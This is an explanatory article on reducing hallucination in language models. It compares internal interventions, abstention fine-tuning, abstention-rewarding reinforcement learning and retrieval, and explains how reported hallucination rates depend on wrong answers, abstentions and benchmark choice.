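# Reducing hallucination in language models: interpretability methods compared with abstention training, calibration rewards and retrieval

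## Hallucination and the four ways to reduce it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their answers are fluent but sometimes false. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement a *hallucination* when a model presents it as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations slightly more narrowly as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

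Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly downloadable model, for his own birthday and told it to respond only if it knew (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Developers have four broad ways to reduce such errors. They can read or change the model's internal computation while it runs. They can train it on examples of *abstention* (declining to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know"). They can score its answers during training so that abstaining gets a higher score than a bad guess. Or they can find documents and have the model answer from them.

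### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network made of many simple units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called *weights*. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones it receives and passes them on. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models that Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied in *Detection Without Correction*, has 28 layers, each of which passes on 3,584 numbers per token. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the text.

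After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

A language model first learns its weights in *pretraining*. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (Bengio, Clare et al. 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model stores whatever it retains about chemistry or bookbinders in its weights, with no separate table of facts that anyone could look up or correct.

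Further training then turns the base model into something people can use. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and it learns to imitate them. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers typically alternate between this kind of training and testing until the model performs as they want.

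The finished model is only one component of a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that adds web access and other software to several models. A low error rate for ChatGPT with search on therefore partly reflects the search.

### Why the answer is fluent with or without the fact

In a made-up example, someone asks a model without web access for the birth year of Tilda Marrowby, a bookbinder in nineteenth-century Hull. She was born in 1847, and the only record of this is in one issue of a local history newsletter.

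The pretraining text contained many sentences in which a name and a trade come shortly before a year, so the network gives high probability to a number beginning with 18, whatever it has stored about Marrowby. Perhaps 1862 gets 4 per cent and its neighbours a little less. No step checks the year against a record. The software picks a token and the reader sees "1862". If the weights did hold the fact, the correct year, 1847, might get 95 per cent, but the answer would look just as confident.

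More pretraining fixes some errors but not hallucination. OpenAI points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Similarly, an algorithm can learn to sort photographs into cats and dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to tell a pet's birthday from its picture.

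Kalai and colleagues made the point into a theorem. They compared writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors when the two come in equal numbers. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities drift from the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates to each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the authors argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining. It follows that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The theorem assumes a model that fits its training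 text well. A program that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors at all, so later training is free to bring the rate down, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading of models rewards guessing instead.

But a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to just before the fact and had it supply the rest. To check recall, they asked four questions about the fact, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject, and required most responses to each question to be correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to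 write out their reasoning first.

Rare facts show the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages, against 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Among the stored facts, it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Wikipedia is probably the best case, since developers are likely to favour it in pretraining, and a newsletter from Hull has no such advantage. So 1847 may be missing from the weights, or it may be stored but not recalled, and we can't tell which from the answer "1862".

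### False claims and unsupported claims

Suppose the user pastes the newsletter into the prompt, and it misprints 1847 as 1874. If the model answers "1874", it follows its source but makes a false claim, whereas "1847" is true but has no support in the source. Which answer is a mistake depends on the request. Huang (2026) makes the same point in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, using a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is wrong if the user asks who holds the office today, but right if the user asks who holds it according to the document.

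Many authors call agreement with the world *factuality* and agreement with the supplied text *faithfulness*. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" cause more trouble because their definitions vary. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source document and "extrinsic" for additions that the source cannot verify. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the benchmark HalluLens counts any response without support in the supplied text as intrinsic, and any response without support in the expected pretraining knowledge as extrinsic. Two papers that both report fewer extrinsic hallucinations may therefore have counted different things. It is clearer to use "factual error"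 for a claim that is false about the world and "unsupported claim" for one that the supplied document does not back.

### What each method does to the answer "1862"

Internal intervention draws on *interpretability*, the study of what networks compute between input and output. Its simplest tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers in which another model with web search had marked each name, date and citation as supported or not. Their basic probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, sums the products and converts the total into a probability that the current token belongs to a fabrication. On the Marrowby question, a score above a set threshold at "1862" would halt the answer and replace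 it with "I don't know". In their test, reducing hallucination meaningfully this way also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, *steering* changes them while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at a chosen layer. Researchers often get the vector by subtracting the average activations for one group of examples, such as false answers, from the average for another, such as true ones. Steering could move the model from "1862" towards "I don't know". It can also make a model more likely to invent an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that activating internal signals for a known answer made Claude assert that an unknown person played chess. A fixed vector cannot supply the year 1847, because the same numbers are added whatever the question is,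 so any right answer must already be in the weights or the prompt.

In abstention fine-tuning, developers sample a model's answers to many questions, find the questions it usually gets wrong, and train it to answer "I don't know" to those. If this behavior carries over to new questions, the model also abstains when asked about Marrowby.

Developers can put the year itself into the training examples, which may correct the answer to that one question. But models learn new facts slowly this way, and those facts increase hallucination once learned, according to Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited in *InstructReplay* (2026). *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the increase as forgetting, in which training on unfamiliar facts damages the model's recall of facts it already had.

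RL can teach the same "I don't know" response through scoring. In a talk with the same title as the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one of Kalai's co-authors proposed 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and the model's best guess about Marrowby has a 4% chance of being right. Guessing then scores −0.92 on average (0.04 − 0.96), while abstaining scores 0. Over many such questions, training makes the model more likely to abstain where its guesses are mostly wrong.

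*Retrieval* changes what the model reads without changing its weights or how it computes activations. A search component looks for documents about Marrowby and places the newsletter in the prompt, and the model writes "1847". The search may miss the newsletter or return a document about a different Marrowby, and the model may read the right page but still answer from its weights. Huang notes that failing to find evidence, choosing the wrong source to trust or failing to use the passage correctly can each produce the same wrong answer.

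### Correcting an answer and withholding one

A model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 incorrectly. If one method turns 30 of the wrong answers into "I don't know" and another turns 30 of them into right answers, both halve the number of wrong answers. But the user still has only 40 right answers with the first method and has 70 with the second. Any comparison of the four families has to distinguish between these two outcomes.

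| Method | What it changes | If 1847 is absent from the weights | If 1847 is stored but unrecalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal intervention | Activations, or whether the answer goes out | "I don't know" | "I don't know"; possibly 1847 |
| Abstention fine-tuning | Weights, through examples | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Abstention-rewarding RL | Weights, through scores | "I don't know" | "I don't know"; sometimes 1847 |
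| Retrieval | The text the model reads | 1847, if the search finds the record | 1847, if the search finds the record |

Each entry shows the best result the method can normally achieve. When the model lacks a fact, only retrieval can supply it, and the other three methods can at best replace a wrong answer with an abstention. The entries in the last column are less settled.

RL has the better evidence there. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for correct answers, not for abstaining, and removed from the test any question about a fact that also appeared in training. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms; for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it went from 30% to 46%. Most of the gain came from facts the models could already recall in some samples before training. RL corrected about 84% of the failures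 where the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of 128 such samples, but only 6–13% where it had appeared in none. RL brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions where these models started at around 4–5% correct. Training can therefore produce more than abstentions, though a reward can strengthen an answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

The case for internal methods is mostly theoretical. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three models rank candidate answers using scores from their internal states and scores from their outputs. The internal scores revealed 40% more knowledge on average. But ranking a correct answer above a wrong one doesn't mean a model will produce the correct answer unprompted, and on 56% of the questions all 1,000 answers that a model generated were wrong. Roy and colleagues steered seven models along the direction that separates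 wrong answers from right ones, at six strengths each, and corrected 0% of the wrong answers. They intervened at only one layer and one position, so a more elaborate intervention might do better, and their largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

We should therefore ask whether interpretability reduced hallucination as much as the other methods did. A probe or steering vector that only produces abstentions should be compared with abstention training that loses equally many correct answers. An internal method that is claimed to recover facts has to beat RL on facts the model stored, and it has to be compared with retrieval, which can also supply facts the model never stored. These comparisons are harder for the leading models, because the companies that build them report falling error rates for products that may combine several of these methods.

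## Measuring a reduction: wrong answers, refusals and correct answers

On a test of N short questions with known answers, c responses are correct, w are wrong and a are abstentions. When a developer reports that hallucination fell by half, the figure depends on which of these numbers go into the fraction, so the same change to a model can look large or small.

*Wrong-answer share* is w/N, the wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. *Coverage* is (c + w)/N, the share of questions the model chose to answer. The *error rate when answering* is w/(c + w). Someone who already has an answer on the screen needs the error rate when answering, because it is the chance that the answer is wrong. As Huang sets out, the three fit together:

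wrong-answer share = coverage × error rate when answering

So a model can lower its wrong-answer share just by answering fewer questions, even if its answers are as unreliable as before.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two other measures. Its "hallucination rate" is w/(w + a), the share of questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Its headline score is correct minus wrong, (c − w)/N, on a scale from −100 to 100.

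### One table, three reductions

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, on a set of hard questions called SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
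|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | c/N | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong-answer share | w/N | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | a/N | 1% | 52% |
| Coverage | (c + w)/N | 99% | 48% |
| Error rate when answering | w/(c + w) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong among not-correct | w/(w + a) | 99% | 33% |
| Correct minus wrong | 100 × (c − w)/N | −51 | −4 |

OpenAI could truthfully report that hallucination fell by 49 percentage points, 22 percentage points or 65 percent, depending on the measure. The 22-point fall is the one that matters to a user who has just received an answer, because it covers only the questions the model answered. When gpt-5-thinking-mini does answer, it is still wrong more often than right. The older model answers a slightly higher share of all questions correctly.

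If o4-mini had refused questions at random until its coverage matched gpt-5-thinking-mini's 48%, it would have answered about 36% of the questions wrongly and 12% correctly. Random refusal would therefore produce 39 of the 49 points by which the wrong-answer share fell, but it would also halve the number of correct answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave almost as many correct answers as o4-mini, so it was either much better than chance at picking which questions to decline, or it knew more. These are two separate models, and the totals aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

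The choice between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses p points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75p per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26p. The two tie at p = 2/49, or about 0.04. o4-mini looks better on accuracy only because accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers (p = 0). If a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better choice.

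### Counting the correct answers that a method throws away

A model can abstain more often without giving fewer correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark whose questions come from a database of linked facts, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the reference description in 38.8% of their responses. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and the totals do not show how many of those they would have answered correctly.

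Measuring over-refusal requires question-by-question results for the same model before and after a change. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, count a needless abstention whenever the original model answered correctly and the modified one declines. They trained Gemma-2-9B in two ways and tested it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The first method, knowledge probing, is a form of abstention fine-tuning. The second, their own method VeriFY, trains the model to check its first answer with a related question and abstain if the results conflict.

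| Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA | Correct | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| VeriFY (one variant) | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

Knowledge probing does best on the share of wrong answers. It cut wrong answers by 15.1 points but added 13.4 points of needless abstentions, while VeriFY cut them by 12.0 points and added 4.5. Altinisik and colleagues summarise the effect of needless abstentions as *recall*, which here means correct answers divided by the sum of correct answers and needless abstentions. Recall was 82.8% for knowledge probing and 94.3% for VeriFY.

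Their results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, show why a percentage reduction in wrong answers can be misleading on its own. A rule that made the model abstain whenever its sampled answers disagreed cut wrong answers from 40.5% to 1.7% of questions, a 96% reduction, but it also cut correct answers from 55.5% to 14.8%.

The count of needless abstentions can be too high. If the original model guessed correctly, the count treats the question as known, and a modified model that reasonably declines to answer it is marked as abstaining needlessly. Sampling the original model several times and counting only the questions it usually gets right would reduce the problem. The count also works only for methods applied to the same starting model, so it can't be used to compare a Claude model with a GPT model.

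### How single scores mislead

Wei and colleagues summarize SimpleQA results in one number, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of c/N and c/(c + w). It simplifies to 2c/(2c + 2w + a), the form that *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) reports alongside the three raw shares. Wei and colleagues note that the score has a loophole, because a model that is more than 50% sure of an answer always gains by guessing.

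For weak models the threshold is much lower than that. Let q be the chance that a guess is right. On average, guessing adds 2q to the top of the fraction and 2 to the bottom, while abstaining adds nothing to the top and 1 to the bottom. Guessing therefore raises the F-score whenever q is more than half the F-score the model would get by abstaining. At an F-score of 30%, a model gains by guessing when it is only 16% sure, so training for a high F-score on hard questions trains the model to guess.

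Scoring correct answers minus wrong ones closes that loophole, but a program that refuses everything scores 0. Jackson, Keating and colleagues acknowledge in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among 36 models when Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025. They suggest possibly lowering the penalty for each wrong answer to half a point. Wei and colleagues discuss raising it to 9 points, so that a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are correct. No penalty is right for every use, because a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong answer about a footballer.

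If the rate is wrong answers divided by not-correct responses, a model can look worse after learning something. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52 of every 100 questions, learned the answers to 20 of those 52. It would then get 42 right and 26 wrong, and abstain on 32. It would make no new mistakes, but its rate would rise from 33% to 45% because the denominator excludes correct answers. This matters for any comparison with retrieval, which adds correct answers.

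A low rate on this measure also does not mean that the answers are trustworthy. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26%. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku 16%, so GPT-5 must have answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku 22%. When they did answer, GPT-5 was wrong about 56% of the time and Haiku about 58%. Haiku had a lower hallucination rate because it declined far more often, which is valuable, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

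Refusals cause a similar confusion outside question answering. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often models invent software package names when writing code, both per package name mentioned and per response. A refusal contains no package names, so it lowers the per-response rate but doesn't change the per-mention rate. Refusals ranged from 1.27% of responses for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. Including refusals in the count lowers the latter's per-response rate by nearly a third.

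### What the main benchmarks judge

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Two people answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if they agreed and at least one of four responses from its own models was wrong. Because this selects for hard questions, error rates on SimpleQA are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. They also leave open whether a model that does well on short answers will do well on long ones.

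Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found that SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, along with wrong reference answers and ambiguous wording. For *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut the set to 1,000 questions, balanced the topics and fixed labels. The new set is better at showing whether a small gain is real, but it is no better a guide to everyday error rates because they also favoured questions that leading models got wrong.

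TriviaQA is older and much larger, with 87,622 training questions, which makes it convenient for research on small models. Wei and colleagues consider it too easy for current models. PopQA asks short questions about people and things of widely varying popularity, so researchers can check whether a method helps with obscure subjects or only with famous ones. Its questions concern simple relations such as someone's occupation or birthplace, so a gain on PopQA may not carry over to law or medicine.

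TruthfulQA instead tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a model could do well on it and still invent a birth year for a little-known person. The benchmark scores truthfulness and informativeness separately, because an answer like "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. Many papers report only the share of answers that are both. Huang describes a method that picks words by comparing predictions from different layers of the network. On LLaMA-33B, it raised the combined share from 31.7% to 49.1%. Informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, but truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so someone who saw only the combined score would wrongly conclude that the model had become more truthful.

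LongFact consists of open-ended prompts that call for long answers. Software splits each answer into individual claims and checks them with the help of a search engine. The natural measure is the share of claims that the evidence supports, but a model can raise it by leaving out anything difficult, so the number of supported claims should be reported with it. OpenAI's chart for ChatGPT with browsing, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, includes this number. In the chart, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6% of those from gpt-5-main, the GPT-5 model that answers without extended reasoning. Correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. Some of the improvement may come from shorter or more cautious answers, though the drop in responses with a major error, from 20.6% to 11.6%, is too large to dismiss for that reason.

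CRAG, which Haas and colleagues group with tests of search tools, scores systems that answer using retrieved documents. Huang recommends giving every method the same document collection and scoring the retrieved evidence separately from the answers, to distinguish failures of search from failures of reading. A good CRAG score does not show that the model would do well, or abstain when it should, without search.

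AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's benchmark, comes closest to testing whether a model can identify the questions it cannot answer correctly. The 2025 version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company kept those that were difficult for models from several laboratories. Models answer without search and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The scores therefore reflect how models behave when explicitly invited to abstain, an invitation most users never give.

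The grader has a fourth category, partially correct, for answers that are right but not precise enough, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. These answers add nothing to the headline score. They count only in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so its exact formula is w/(p + w + a), where p is the number of partially correct answers.

Two AA-Omniscience scores may come from different versions of the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of October 2026 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores are not comparable with the first version, and most models score lower on the new one because of these changes alone. The headline score is now called the Net Score. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*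 page, a different model leads on each of accuracy, hallucination rate and Net Score, so the best model for hallucination depends on which measure is used.

AA-Omniscience's questions are all in English and many of its sources are from English-speaking countries, which limits what it can show about other languages. Like SimpleQA, it tests single facts, so it cannot show whether a model will pad a long report with invented detail.

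### Checking a claimed reduction

Seven questions catch most of the ways in which a reported reduction can mislead.

1. What is the denominator? It may be all questions, answered questions, not-correct responses, whole responses or single claims. With the correct, wrong and abstained shares, a reader can work out every rate for short questions. Without them, the figure can't be set beside anyone else's.

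2. How many correct answers did the model lose? Compare the correct share before and after, on the same questions. Where it fell, a useful comparison is with a version of the original model that abstains equally often.

3. How many of the new abstentions are over-refusals? This needs results for each question, preferably with several samples from the original model. A fall in the correct share gives only a minimum, because new correct answers can hide the loss of old ones.

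4. How many claims does the model now make? For long answers, ask for the number of supported claims as well as the error rate.

5. What happened to general ability? Huang cites an intervention on the activations of LLaMA-7B that raised its combined TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 42.3%. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text: its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, went from 2.16 to 2.41. A test of hallucination alone would have missed that.

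6. Who graded the answers, and by what rules? The grader is usually another language model. Under the original SimpleQA rules, a response that names two candidates without choosing is wrong; under the SimpleQA Verified rules it is an abstention. Haas and colleagues also accept a range for many numbers, so that "103 km" now passes for a bicycle race whose listed length is 105 km. Strictness can change the size of a gain too. When researchers added search results to GPT-4's prompt on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, accuracy rose by 47.0 points if every statement in the answer had to be right, and by 31.4 if only the main answer did. Graders also change over time: AA-Omniscience has had three, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put a slight rise in its overall index in August down to better grading.

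7. Was search on or off? Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified once models can use tools, so a change in this setting alone can pass for a large reduction.

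## Fine-tuning a model to say it does not know

The hard part of fine-tuning a model to abstain is choosing which questions to label "I don't know", because developers can find out what the model knows only by testing it.

1. Sample several answers from the model to each question in a large set with reference answers, often TriviaQA.
2. Compare every sampled answer with the reference, either by searching for the reference text in the answer or by having another model judge it.
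3. Sort the questions. A question counts as known if the share of right answers reaches a chosen cut-off, and as unknown otherwise.
4. Relabel. Unknown questions get "I don't know" as their target answer. Known questions keep a correct answer, often one that the model itself wrote.
5. Fine-tune the model on both groups together. Without the known questions it would simply learn to refuse.

The line drawn in step 3 is the model's *knowledge boundary*. Its position depends on the number of samples and the cut-off. For four questions that a model answers correctly 95%, 70%, 30% and 5% of the time, the table gives the rounded chance that each rule labels the question "I don't know".

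| Model is right | One sample | Ten samples, one right is enough | Ten samples, five must be right | Ten samples, all must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 5% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 85% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, labelling the question from a single sample carries a 30% chance of training the model to refuse it. Drawing ten samples and training refusal only when fewer than five are correct reduces that chance to about 5%. More samples make the labels less noisy, while the cut-off sets how sure the model must be to answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a cut-off of five out of ten is about right, and more harmful mistakes call for a higher one.

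Papers differ on how many of ten sampled answers must be right for a question to count as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) requires all ten, while *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) requires only one. Other methods drop the doubtful questions in the middle. *CASAL*, which trains on a model's activations, uses cut-offs at seven and three out of ten.

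### What the first experiments found

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each question once. In its main method, every training example contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right or "I am unsure" if it had not. The trained model therefore always answers and then states its confidence. A variant replaces the answer with a refusal for questions the model got wrong, and later papers tend to use this variant as a baseline.

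On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the refusing variant of LLaMA-13B answered only 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. Of all questions, it got 38% right and 6% wrong, while the same model with ordinary fine-tuning got 67% right and 33% wrong. Refusal training therefore removed most of the wrong answers, but also more than 40% of the correct ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the refusing variant of the smaller LLaMA-7B answered fewer than one question in ten.

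Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that have no answer, such as ones about invented creatures. LLaMA-13B trained with their main method refused 96–98% of these, compared with 2–12% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Those tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench, which avoids this problem by pairing answerable questions with unanswerable ones.

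Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA to say when it doesn't know, then tested it on 11,313 further questions, of which it knew 45% by their all-ten rule. After training, it abstained on 84% of the unknown questions, but also needlessly on 43% of the known ones. Instructing the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know gave more correct answers (37% of all questions against 29%) but far fewer justified refusals. The 84% is also generous, because the all-ten rule treats a question as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten.

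They then trained the same model on labels made for other models.

| Source of the training labels | Correct | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 46.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% | 50.7% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% | 53.1% |

The wrong-answer share is lowest in the last row, where the model is nearly useless, partly because the borrowed labels contain more refusals and partly because they describe a different model's knowledge. Developers therefore have to repeat the sampling for every new model, which *KARL* (2026) lists among the method's main drawbacks.

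Yang and colleagues got a much milder result with their lenient cut-off. They trained Llama-2-chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. The trained model abstained on 48% of the questions that the original model had failed and that training had not fixed, and on 10% of those the original had answered correctly. Accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.3%. The two studies used models of different sizes and counted needless refusals differently, so the cut-off explains only some of the gap. But Cheng and colleagues varied the cut-off on a single model and found that a higher one produced fewer correct answers and more justified refusals.

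Yang and colleagues tested two refinements that keep more of the information in the ten samples. The first puts a statement of confidence, such as "I'm absolutely certain", before each known answer. The model then abstained on 59% of the questions it had failed and 11% of those it had got right, with an accuracy of 73.3%. The second trains on all ten samples separately, so a question with nine right answers contributes nine answers and one refusal. This raised abstention to 68% on the failed questions and 16% on those the model had got right. Neither refinement noticeably lowered GPT-4's grades for replies to ordinary requests, such as summaries.

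### Why ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

Fine-tuning a model on examples that include no refusals can make hallucination worse, because people or other models write the example answers, and some contain facts that the base model never stored.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They sampled 170 answers to each question, more than 15 million in all, and called a fact unknown if the model never produced it, as happened for 36% of the questions. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model on each for up to 50 passes. Because the model answered every test question, lower accuracy meant more wrong answers.

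The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Early in training they did no harm, because it had barely learned them. As it did learn them, accuracy on other questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. A model that has fully learned a set of known facts would score about 44%. If half the facts were unknown, it would score about 36%.

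Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. Accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 96% at the best stopping point to 56% after 50 passes through the training data. The harm also spread across subjects, so that learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short questions, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other models.

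*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism by which fine-tuning teaches a model to guess. Suppose the training set gives 1847 as the birth year of Tilda Marrowby, the invented bookbinder of Hull. Nothing in the weights links her name to that year, so the easiest way for training to reduce the error is to make typical years more probable after any unfamiliar name. Over many such examples, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions with a plausible, specific guess by default.

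They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each. When they instead labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. A control model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

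The control shows why accurate labels matter, and why the same process can either cause hallucination or reduce it. Other mechanisms probably contribute. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Forgetting old facts may also contribute.

Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the facts the model did not know. They also tried relabelling those facts "I don't know". When the model did not know half the facts in the training set, training without relabelling produced a model that answered every question and was right 43.0% of the time at the best stopping point. With relabelling, it answered 58.7% of questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Correct answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% of all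 questions, and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. Relabelling also protected against overtraining, since accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Their results also show that training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training only on facts it always got right (40.5%). A strict cut-off would relabel many of the questions it sometimes got right as "I don't know".

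### What Meta and Microsoft published

Large laboratories rarely describe this part of their training, but Meta did in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Citing the finding of Gekhman and colleagues, Meta decided that the training after pretraining should teach Llama 3 to recognize which facts it already has, and should not try to give it new ones.

Meta takes a snippet of the pretraining text and has Llama 3 write a factual question about it. Meta then samples several answers from Llama 3, but does not report how many. Llama 3 scores each answer for informativeness and for correctness against the snippet. If the answers are consistently informative and consistently wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which goes into the training data. Meta adds a limited set of human-labelled examples on sensitive topics where the pretraining text often contains errors.

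Meta's method differs from the academic versions in two ways. The questions come from text the model was trained on, so a failure often means that it cannot recall a fact it has seen. Meta also creates refusals only for consistent failures, so the boundary is lenient. Meta's description includes no measurement of how much this step reduced hallucination.

Later papers have tested simplified versions of Meta's method, including the "knowledge probing" baseline of Altinisik and colleagues. On Gemma-2-9B, this baseline caused almost one needless abstention for every wrong answer it removed. It labels each question from a single sampled answer, so Meta's requirement that the model fail consistently should produce fewer needless abstentions.

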